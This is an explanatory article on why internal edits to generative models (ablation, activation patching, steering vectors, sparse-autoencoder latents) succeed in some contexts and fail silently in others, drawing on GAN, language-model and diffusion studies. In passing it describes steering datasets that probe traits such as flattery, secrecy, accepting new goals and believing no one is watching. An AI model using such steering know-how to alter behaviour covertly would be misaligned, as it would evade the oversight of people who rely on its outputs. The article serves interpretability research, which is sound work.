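# Why edits inside generative models work in some contexts and fail silently in others

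## What an internal edit is and how it can fail unnoticed

An internal edit, or internal intervention, overwrites or shifts some of the numbers a generative model computes between input and output. A generative model is a neural network that produces something new, usually an image or a passage of text. The numbers it computes as it runs are called its activity, and they differ from one input to the next. An edit doesn't change the input or the weights, which are the numbers set by training.

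Researchers make such edits to learn what a part of the network does and to control behaviour without retraining. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, removed the trees from generated pictures of churches by switching off a small set of internal channels. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, shifted the activity of a chat model so that it agreed with a user who proposed eating dessert at every meal. With the opposite shift, the model politely warned the user about sugar and fat.

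An edit can also fail without anyone noticing. A network is a long calculation that accepts any array of numbers with the right shape, so a badly chosen edit rarely causes a crash or a warning, and the model still produces a picture or a paragraph. In a silent failure, the researcher applies the edit correctly and no error appears, but the intended change is absent, reversed, or produced by an unintended route.

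### How an edit reaches the output

Image generators and language models are both chains of layers, each computing new numbers from earlier ones. If r is the activity at one layer and f is all the later layers combined, the output is x = f(r). An edit at that layer replaces r with an altered r′, and the output becomes f(r′). The edit can affect the output only through f, so the output stays the same if f(r′) = f(r).

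Adding a vector v to r changes the output by f(r + v) − f(r). If f were linear, this change would be the same for every r. Real networks are not linear, so the change depends on r, which depends on everything else in the picture or the prompt. The same edit can therefore have a slightly different effect on each input.

The image generators discussed here are part of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. Each layer of the generator produces a stack of activity maps with the same spatial layout as the image, usually at a lower resolution. Each channel in the stack is called a unit, and its map shows how active the unit is at each location in the image.

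The activity of some units matches recognisable things in the image. Bau and colleagues enlarged a unit's map to the size of the image, kept the places where activity passed a threshold, and compared them with the region that a separate image-labelling program marked as an object such as a sofa. For one unit in the fourth layer of a living-room generator, the overlap was 29% of the two regions' combined area. Of the generator's 14 convolutional layers, the first had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and layers 10 onwards had units that matched colours, edges and materials. An edit to a sofa unit in layer 4 therefore passes through about ten more layers before the image is produced.

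A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it. For one layer at one position,

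stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Before a layer uses the stream, a normalisation step divides it by a factor proportional to its overall size, so adding a large vector shrinks the share of everything already there. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a steered model soon has its own steered words as input.

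Because the stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 10 is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons subtract what earlier layers added. Later layers can also change their output after an edit. If a researcher removes a component, later layers may compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

### The main kinds of edit

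Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input.

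Forcing units on is the reverse of ablating them. Bau and colleagues choose a spot on the maps of a group of units and set the units there to a constant k, which is their average activity at places where a given object appears. They count the units as a cause of the object if forcing them on makes it appear and ablating them makes it disappear.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. To find where a model handles landmarks, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's activity. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's activity with the saved copy, and checks whether the logits move from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so a shift points to the parts that deal with the landmark. Copying activity from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests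 whether the activity is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that either finding covers only the kind of prompts tested.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h becomes h + m·d

d = (average of h over prompts that show the behaviour) − (average of h over prompts that do not)

Here h is the stream at one layer, d is the steering vector, and m is a multiplier whose size sets the strength of the push and whose sign sets its direction. Panickssery and colleagues built their two sets in pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, where they recorded the activity. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share and leaves their differences in d, including unintended ones. If the flattering answer were always (A), d would be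 partly a vector for the letter A. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters for this reason. Panickssery's team added their vectors at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan's team added theirs only at the last token position, so the same formula can describe somewhat different edits.

A function vector is a steering vector made in a different way. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a model prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and summed the average outputs of the few attention heads that mattered most. Adding this sum to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

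A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate tool that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *Gemma Scope* (2024) calls these directions latents to distinguish them from the concepts the model is supposed to represent. A researcher can steer with a latent's direction in place of d.

### Three questions that one test merges

A typical test applies the edit, looks at the output and reports a score. That score runs three questions together:

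1. Did the activity change at the edited layer?
2. Did the output change as intended?
3. Did it change by the intended route?

Comparing r with r′ shows whether the activity changed. The check takes little compute, and it is useful because ablating a unit that was already at zero on a particular image changes nothing.

An edit can change a layer without changing the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) took prompts whose answer was London and tried to steer two small language models towards Paris. The vector had no effect on either model at the middle layer, the usual choice, but the same method redirected the completions at a later layer. Billa attributes this to the middle layers holding the fact in a form that later layers have yet to convert, so that a plain difference of averages does not line up with the output. To test this, Billa applied the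 model's final readout to its intermediate layers and counted how often the correct token ranked first. Over 24 families of concepts, the best score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. These tasks all had one-token answers, and steering at the middle layer did work well in Billa's demonstration on refusal.

The hardest thing to establish is how an edit produced its result. Suppose a model keeps a running total, which is now 7, the next instruction is "add 3", and a researcher edits the activity so that the total should be 9. If the model answers 12, it may have added 3 to 9, or the edit may have just raised the logit for "12". Changing the instruction to "add 5" distinguishes these cases, because the model will answer 14 if the edit changed the total and still answer 12 if it only promoted that answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026),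 in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on a task whose rules they knew, and they argue that the same answer need not come from the same computation. The same doubt applies to patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows mathematically that patching along a badly chosen direction can create a new contribution to an MLP's output, which changes the result through a path the model was not using.

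Someone who only wants a different answer on a fixed set of prompts may not care how the edit produces it, but this matters if they expect the edit to work on prompts they have not tried.

### The possible outcomes

A hypothetical edit might use a steering vector to make a model flatter its users less. Once the edit has changed the model's activity, the answers to the other two questions give six outcomes worth distinguishing.

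| Outcome | Output as intended? | Intended route? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes | Shown a weak poem, the model now points out its faults. |
| No effect | No | – | Shown a business plan, it praises the plan exactly as before. |
| Reversed effect | No, the opposite | – | Shown a faulty proof, it praises the proof more warmly than before. |
| Fading effect | Only at first | Unclear | Its review of a novel opens with two faults and ends by calling the book flawless. |
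| Right output, wrong route | Yes | No | It picks the critical answer in a quiz because that answer is labelled (B). |
| Success with side effects | Yes, and more changes too | Yes | It criticises the poem fairly and then gets simple sums wrong. |

Each outcome describes an edit on a particular input, so the same vector can produce different outcomes on different inputs. Four of the six outcomes are silent failures. A fading effect counts as one because the intended change is missing from the later part of the answer. Success with side effects doesn't meet the definition, though it is just as easy to miss.

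Something close to the fading case has been observed. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE latents to push models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B broke off 3.8% of the time with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the edit was still active. Side effects are more familiar. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse, so they kept m within a limited range. Billa measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, a change that a test of the target behaviour alone would not reveal.

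### Why an average hides most of this

Published scores are mostly averages over many inputs. Suppose one edit raises the logit of the desired answer by 1 on each of 100 prompts. Another raises it by 4 on half of them and lowers it by 2 on the other half. A third raises it by 4 on 25 prompts and does nothing on the other 75. All three have an average effect of +1, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. Tan and colleagues found that in several of their 40 datasets, a vector moved almost half the inputs the wrong way, and they point out that earlier work had looked mainly at aggregate behaviour. With images, an average over all positions would mix buildings, where a door can appear, with sky, where it cannot. A steering vector is also an average of individual differences, and Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is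 less reliable when those differences point in different directions.

Steering's effect may vary partly because some prompts make the behaviour more likely to begin with. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour, and that examples in the prompt add their own amount as evidence. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a behaviour's probability from 50% to 88%, but if the prompt left it at 0.25%, the same addition raises it only to 1.8%, which a researcher reading a handful of answers would miss. The paper's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.98 with its observed behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit them. However, the proposal explains missing effects better than reversed ones. A fixed addition should shift the log-odds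 in the same direction on every input, but Tan and colleagues measured the log-odds between two answers, as the difference between their logits, and often saw them shift in the opposite direction.

Checking inputs one by one reveals where an edit has no effect or the opposite effect. It misses a fading effect if the test stops at the first token, or a side effect that nobody measures. It also misses an edit that produces the right output through the wrong mechanism, because every output is correct until the set-up changes. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built a vector from questions in which the letter C stood for "expected" behaviour, and the vector made the model favour C. When they gave that meaning to another letter without changing the vector, the vector still pushed the model largely towards C. On a different dataset of social judgements,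 the vectors mostly favoured whichever letter carried the meaning.

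## Testing one edit in many places in an image generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 units at many places in generated pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, but almost never in the sky or on trees. The edit was identical each time, so the difference must come from the rest of the network's activity.

The generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. Training used no labels for doors or trees, so anything a generator learned about where doors belong came from the photographs.

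The door edits go into layer 4, which has 512 units. Each unit's map has 8 × 8 locations and the finished image has 256 × 256 pixels, so one location corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Later layers blend in activity from neighbouring locations.

### Finding the units that draw an object

The search starts by measuring intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between a unit's active region and an object as a share of their combined area. A high IoU doesn't show that the unit draws the object. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined one unit in a kitchen generator that matched windows. Its peak activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows when this unit had low activity, so other units can probably draw them too.

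To test for cause, Bau's team made two edited versions of each image. In one they set a group of units to the constant k at a chosen location, and in the other they set the same units to zero. The average causal effect (ACE) compares the two:

ACE = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the two edited images, s is 1 if an image-labelling program finds the object at the location and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over random images and locations. If a tree is present at 60% of locations with the units on and at 10% with them off, the ACE is 0.5. The team also divided the ACE by how common the object normally is, so that effects on rare objects, such as doors, could be compared with effects on common ones, such as trees.

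Objects tend to depend on several units at once, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Instead of trying them all, the researchers gave every unit a dial α between 0 and 1. Turning a unit's dial up moves its activity further towards k in the "on" image and further towards zero in the "off" image:

- on: α·k + (1 − α)·r
- off: (1 − α)·r

They adjusted all 512 dials together by gradient descent to raise the ACE, with a penalty that kept each dial low unless turning it up raised the ACE. The 20 units with the highest settings became the causal set for that object. Half the locations used in the search already contained the object, and the other half lacked it but would gain it if all 512 units were set to k.

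### What switching units off can remove

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues partly removed trees from generated church pictures by ablating the 20 units that best matched trees. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator drew walls and windows where the trees had hidden them. In pictures of conference rooms, ablating sets of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows.

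Ablation could also repair pictures. By looking at the images that most activated each unit, a person could find 20 units associated with visible flaws in about ten minutes. Ablating them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score means they are more alike. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. This test used generated images in which the flaw-related units were highly active, so the gain applies to the generator's bad pictures and not to its typical ones. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, gives different FID figures, 52.87 and 32.11, but an improvement of similar size.

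Other objects were harder to remove. Ablating the table and chair units in conference rooms made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room chairs. In some scenes, the windows only shrank or were replaced by something similar, such as a painting.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object's resistance to removal depends on how optional the generator has learned it is. Conference rooms need chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the training photographs would have included few rooms without them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Every set had 20 units, which makes objects comparable but also makes objects that depend on few units easier to remove. In a dining-room generator, for example, 31 units in layer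 3 matched tables or parts of tables. Chairs might survive because other chair units were still on, or because later layers made up for the loss, as some do in language models.

Ablating more units would help separate these explanations, but it can also damage the rest of the image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the fake watermarks that a different church generator had learned from stock photographs. Out of 1,000 unedited images, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units removed all the middle watermarks but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left 4 and began to distort the churches.

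### The same door in different places

In the door experiment, Bau and colleagues set the 20 door units at a single location on the layer 4 map to k, their average activity where doors appear. They left the other units and locations unchanged. In the examples on buildings, the new doors differed in size, orientation, material and style, and each matched its building. Where a door already existed nearby, the edit could enlarge it.

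At most locations, no door appeared. The team grouped the results by what the picture originally showed at the edited location. Doors appeared in buildings, particularly where there had been bricks or, especially, a window. The edit had almost no effect in trees and sky.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment, but they picked the 20 units by IoU instead of by causal search and forced each one to a level that it normally exceeds only 1% of the time. They tested every location in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. The pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing the units or setting their level.

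Counting doors with an image-labelling program could have exaggerated the contrast. The program was trained on ordinary scenes, and the researchers note that it performs poorly on images unlike its training data, so it might miss a door floating in the sky. However, a person looking at the published example of an insertion into a tree sees no door either.

In these silent failures of the "no effect" kind, layer 4 changes exactly as intended, but the finished picture shows an ordinary church with no visible effect from the edit.

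### Following the signal through the later layers

To see where the effect was lost, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 units at a sample of locations and measured how much every later layer changed. Some channels normally have much larger values than others, so they divided each channel's change by its usual size before averaging. They also plotted insertions with a visible result separately from those without one. The small change at layer 4 grew through later layers and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the last before the layer that produces the image's colours, the change was larger for insertions near buildings than for those near trees and sky.

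This places the loss in the later layers, but the measurement adds up changes of every kind. A layer could change by the same amount after an insertion on a wall and one in the sky, even if the change on the wall is the start of a door frame and the change in the sky is a slightly different cloud. The total also doesn't show whether later layers cancelled the door signal or the signal never developed.

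### Whether later layers reject the door

Bau and colleagues write that the choice of a door at layer 4 can be "vetoed later" if the object doesn't suit its context. "Vetoed" suggests that the later layers register a door in the sky and then suppress it, but the units that still have their sky values may just outweigh the door signal. The edit sets 20 units at one location. The other 492 units there keep the values they had for sky, as do all 512 units at any of the 63 other locations that also cover sky.

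A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a unit in a later layer helps to draw door frames. It adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The 20 door units contribute +3. The other units contribute +2 if they describe a wall and −4 if they describe sky. On a wall the sum is 5, so the unit helps to draw a door frame. In the sky the sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero and no door appears. The calculation includes no test of whether doors belong in the sky. A door signal of +5 would overcome the −4, so the −4 is not a real veto, which would hold however strong the signal was.

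The paper's appendix favours the outweighing explanation, because it says that setting *all* the units at a location to k "will tend to strongly cause the target class". If so, later layers can draw a door once all the units there represent one. But the remark is about locations in general, and the sky could be an exception. The causal search also used only door-free locations where the full edit worked, which suggests it failed at some others.

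*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* provides more evidence from a different generator, StyleGAN2. The method treats one layer as a memory that maps the features arriving at a location to the features drawn there. A user copies a treetop's features and pastes them onto a tower. The method then changes the layer's weights in a single direction so that tower tops in general produce treetop features. The unaltered later layers rendered trees growing out of towers, a combination the researchers don't expect in any training photograph. The later layers could also render an object from its features when every other location was set to zero, so the features didn't need suitable surroundings to produce a recognisable shape.

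The same study also contains opposing evidence. Over 10,000 images, a change from domes to spires converted 92% of the dome pixels, but a change from domes to trees converted only 49%. The stranger combination was harder to produce, even with whole feature vectors replaced. In a separate experiment on kitchens, where adding a window normally makes reflections appear on shiny tables, Bau and colleagues changed one layer's weights in one direction so that new windows made the reflections weaker. If a rule about windows and tables can be that compact, a compact rule against doors in the sky is plausible. These experiments show what later layers can draw, although they alter weights and so are not internal edits in the sense used here.

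Three experiments on the original church generator would help to settle the matter:

| Experiment at a sky location | Expected if the door is outweighed | Expected if later layers reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Force on more and more units, from 20 up to all 512 | Doors become more common as the number grows | Doors stay absent |
| Measure activity typical of doors at each later layer, instead of total change | It never becomes strong | It becomes strong and then falls |
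| Find later units that respond to a door forced into the sky, and switch them off | There is still no door | A door appears |

The first experiment could mislead on its own. If 512 door-like units at one location produce no door, the sky at neighbouring locations may still be outweighing them, so the edited patch would have to be enlarged too. The third experiment comes closest to a direct test of a veto, provided that switching the same units off doesn't also make doors appear where nobody inserted any.

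The authors leave the mechanism unexplained and end by asking why a door cannot be inserted in the sky and how the generator suppresses the signal. Describing the signal as "outweighed" fits the available evidence a little better than "vetoed" and assumes less. It also resembles an account of language models in which a steering vector competes with evidence in the prompt.

### Limits on edits to the input

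A year after *GAN Dissection*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) found a similar dependence on context in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*. They changed the list of random numbers z that a generator starts from, not its internal layers. For each kind of edit, such as zooming in or making the image redder, they learned a direction w so that the image from z + αw looked like an ordinary photo edit of the image from z. They used BigGAN, a generator that also takes a class label such as "goldfinch", and used the same direction for every class.

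The redness direction recoloured jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow. Another colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. The researchers suspected that the training photographs were the cause, because they show sports cars in many colours and fire engines in few. To check, they compared the variety in the photographs with how far the direction could move the generated images, using 100 classes for each kind of change. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. In a small generator of handwritten digits, adding shifted and zoomed digits to the training data extended the range of edits that worked, which is better evidence that the data matter.

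Unedited units could still outweigh an edit to z, even though every layer recomputes its activity from the new z, because z isn't BigGAN's only input. BigGAN also feeds the class label into each of its blocks (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*), so the label "fire engine" enters repeatedly while the edit enters through z. StyleGAN, which has no class label, did produce green faces, though its training photographs contain none. The two generators differ in other ways, and Jahanian and colleagues also applied the edit at a different point in StyleGAN, so this is only a hint that the class label matters.

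### Edits at different steps of a diffusion model

Many current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. They start from random noise and gradually remove it over a series of steps, often about 50, until an image remains. The same network runs at every step, so a researcher has to choose which steps to edit as well as which part of the network.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) compared edits made at different times during image generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity and found latents that matched objects and styles. To control layout, they strengthened an object's latents in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, using a program to check whether the object's centre lay in the chosen quarter.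 To control style, they added a latent such as "cartoon" across the whole image, and tested this on 1,000 prompts.

| Stage of generation | Object in chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Strength setting for layout | Style edits counted as successful | Visual change after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 1,000 | 78% | 0.11 |

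Layout edits worked early and style edits worked best in the middle. The success rates for style edits need careful reading because any increase in the image's similarity to the target concept counted as a success. By that measure, 78% of the final-stage edits succeeded, though they changed only small details of texture. Early style edits, in contrast, rearranged the whole picture without giving it the style.

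The layout comparison has a weakness too. The early edits used ten times the strength setting of the middle ones, so timing wasn't the only difference. But the middle edits already distorted the pictures without moving the objects, so it's doubtful that more strength would have helped. In one middle-stage edit, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup at the top left turned into another book.

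This is probably because the layout is settled by then. The researchers could predict roughly where objects would end up from the network's activity at the first step, and the predictions improved little after the halfway point. By the middle stage, the partly cleaned image that passes from one step to the next already contains the book. An edit to the network's activity leaves that image in place, much as the door edit leaves the sky in place.

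*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* reports the opposite trend in a 2026 case study of removing disturbing content, where edits at later steps had stronger effects and changed the image more. The images also tended to become safer at later steps without any edit, so the edit can't account for all of the improvement. The best time to edit probably depends on the model and on what the edit is meant to change. For diffusion models that produce text, *TRACESTEER* (2026) similarly warns that one fixed strength can be too weak in the early steps, when errors form, and too strong in the later ones, when it may disturb words that were already right. Its method learns a strength for each step, based partly on how uncertain the model's last predictions were.

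In two cases the arithmetic of diffusion itself explains how an edit gets lost. The first involves guidance, a common technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network runs once with the prompt, giving a prediction c, and once without it, giving u. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = c + w(c − u)

Suppose an edit shifts a prediction by e. If the researcher applies it to both runs, the shift cancels in the bracket and the guided prediction moves by only e. Applying it only to the run with the prompt moves the guided prediction by (1 + w)e, which is 8.5 times as far at w = 7.5, the setting in the Stable Diffusion experiments. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that their edits inhibited each other when they added the same latent to both runs of SDXL. They solved this by adding the latent in the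 run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other. Under the same simple assumptions, that moves the guided prediction by (1 + 2w)e.

The second case occurs in the update from one step to the next. The sampler estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise, then adds some of that noise back to get the input for the next step. An edit that changes the noise prediction therefore shifts these two terms in opposite directions, and the shifts can cancel. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes a remedy by Kwon, Jeong and Uh, who use the edited activity only for the clean-image estimate and the original activity for the noise added back. The cancellation need not be complete, though. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the same kind of edit to both terms and can still add a smile to a face.

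Neither of these explanations covers every dependence on context. In SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, Surkov and colleagues found that one block of layers was good for editing local details "as long as the context is relevant", which seems similar to the church doors. Their latents did better than simpler methods on eight of nine kinds of edit, but not on removing objects. A common failure was that the object disappeared from the edited region but turned up elsewhere in the picture, so checking only that region would have missed it.

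## Testing a steering vector input by input

Bau's team could see where the door edit failed because they recorded its effect at each location separately. Researchers can similarly test a steering vector by applying it to many prompts and recording its effect on each one. Tests on multiple-choice questions have found that steering shifts the model's output in the wrong direction for about a third of inputs.

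### Measuring the effect on one input

The easiest behaviour to measure is a choice between two answers. The model gives each answer a logit, and the logit difference shows which one it prefers:

LD = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the unwanted answer

The wanted answer is the one that shows the behaviour the vector is meant to promote, even if that behaviour is undesirable. LD is the log-odds of the wanted answer when only these two answers are counted. It is more informative than the probability, which hardly changes near 0% and 100%.

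Tan and colleagues measured LD at seven multipliers m, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope is

steerability = Σ m·LD(m) / Σ m²

A positive slope means LD rises as the vector gets stronger. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because the vector moves the model's output away from the wanted answer.

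Suppose a researcher builds a vector to make a model admit uncertainty and tests it on six questions at three multipliers. These invented results show LD for each question:

| Question about | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = +1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | −4.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Share prices | −5.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| A coin toss | −1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| An election | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
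| A disputed painting | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| A rare disease | 0.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| **Average** | −1.9 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The vector improves the average but has the wrong effect on a third of the questions. The average rises steadily, and the number of questions on which the model admits uncertainty increases from two to three. On the painting, however, the vector turns a wanted answer into an unwanted one. On the rare disease, it makes the model more confident without changing its answer, so counting answers would miss the failure. Testing more multipliers wouldn't reveal these failures in the average either, because the slope of the average line always equals the average of the individual slopes.

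### One vector with opposite effects

Tan's team ran this kind of test on 40 datasets. Most contained 1,000 questions that a language model had written to probe one trait or opinion. A typical question presents a statement about working in secret and asks the model whether it would say such a thing. The team used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test the result. Their main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

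Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In the dataset on willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, the steerability values clustered around one positive value, though with a large spread. In the one on preference for immediate rewards, they formed two separate groups. In some datasets, one of the groups had negative steerability, so nearly half the inputs could move the wrong way while the average stayed positive.

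Part of the variation came from the answer labels. In some datasets the vector worked better when the wanted answer was (A), and in others when it was (B). In datasets with yes-or-no answers, it generally worked better when the wanted answer was "Yes". Suppose, for example, that a vector adds 1 to LD by promoting the behaviour and 1.5 to the logit of whichever answer is labelled (A). LD rises by 2.5 when (A) is the wanted answer and falls by 0.5 when (B) is. The average effect is still +1, but half the inputs are anti-steerable.

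It's not clear where this bias comes from. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode the labels as well as the behaviour, but they had balanced the labels in the training data, which should have cancelled any simple preference for one letter. Correcting for the model's usual preference for (A) wouldn't help, because the bias is in how far the vector moves each answer from its starting point. The labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. A bad choice of layer doesn't seem to be responsible, since repeating the layer search on the worst datasets gave the same best layer in almost all of them.

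The team also added text that argued for or against the behaviour. For example, to test a vector for believing that no one is watching, they told the model "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that steered well with ordinary prompts mostly still steered well with the added text. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the added text made steering weaker on average, especially in Qwen.

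To check whether the original vector was at fault, they compared it with a vector built for the new kind of prompt. The original did worse relative to the new vector when the added text had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it matters because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do. It also complicates the proposal by Bigelow's team that steering and the prompt each add a separate amount to the log-odds. If that were exactly right, an argument in the prompt would change where LD starts but not how steeply it rises.

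### Why the training pairs need to agree

Building the vector from better prompts might help. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of training prompt on 36 of these datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer. The researchers built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. They counted an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at m = 1 lowered its LD.

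All seven kinds of prompt improved the average and none was clearly best. Braun's thesis, which describes the experiments in more detail, reports that 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%.

The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, yet they tended to succeed or fail together. Their effects on individual inputs were much less similar. In some comparisons, the inputs that one vector moved furthest were the ones that another moved least. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on the vector, since a different vector for the same behaviour may move it the right way.

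To explain why some datasets steer better than others, Braun and colleagues looked at the pairs behind each vector. Each pair i gives a difference Δᵢ between the activity with the wanted answer and the activity with the unwanted one, and the steering vector d is the average of these differences. Cosine similarity measures how closely a difference points in the direction of the vector:

cos(Δᵢ, d) = (Δᵢ · d) / (|Δᵢ| |d|)

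The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Datasets with a higher average cosine similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

A two-dimensional example shows why. If two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average, the steering vector, is (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each. If they give (1, 4) and (1, −4), the larger components cancel and the vector is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.24, and each difference is about four times as long as the vector. Similarly, in the real data, the differences were typically about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

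Differences that point in opposite directions can also explain why a vector has the reverse effect on some inputs. Suppose three differences lie along one line, with values of +3, +3 and −3. Their average is +1, so the vector pushes the third input away from the intended answer. The average of Δᵢ · d over all the training pairs is always |d|², which can't be negative even if the vector pushes many individual inputs the wrong way.

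The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of activity. Braun projected the activity for wanted and unwanted answers onto the line through their two averages and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where the plus and minus signs stand for wanted and unwanted answers. The measure d′ is therefore the gap between the two averages in units of the typical spread. If both classes follow a bell curve and d′ is 4, only about 2% of the unwanted examples lie closer to the wanted average than to their own. If d′ is 1, about 31% do. In that case, a position along the line says little about which answer the model is representing, so moving the activity along it is less likely to change the answer. Higher values of d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

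A model may distinguish two classes even when they separate poorly along the steering vector. In a dataset that steered badly, Braun used a standard statistical classifier to find another direction, along which the classes separated completely. Averaging the differences had missed this direction. Steering along it might not work any better, though, because a direction can reveal what a model represents without having much influence on its output.

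This is also why the two predictors can't prove what causes a failure. For a small edit, the change in LD on one input is approximately

change in LD ≈ m (g · d)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which changing the activity would raise LD fastest on that input. The input is anti-steerable if g · d is negative. Cosine similarity and d′ describe the training activity, not g, so they are only indirect evidence of how later layers will respond.

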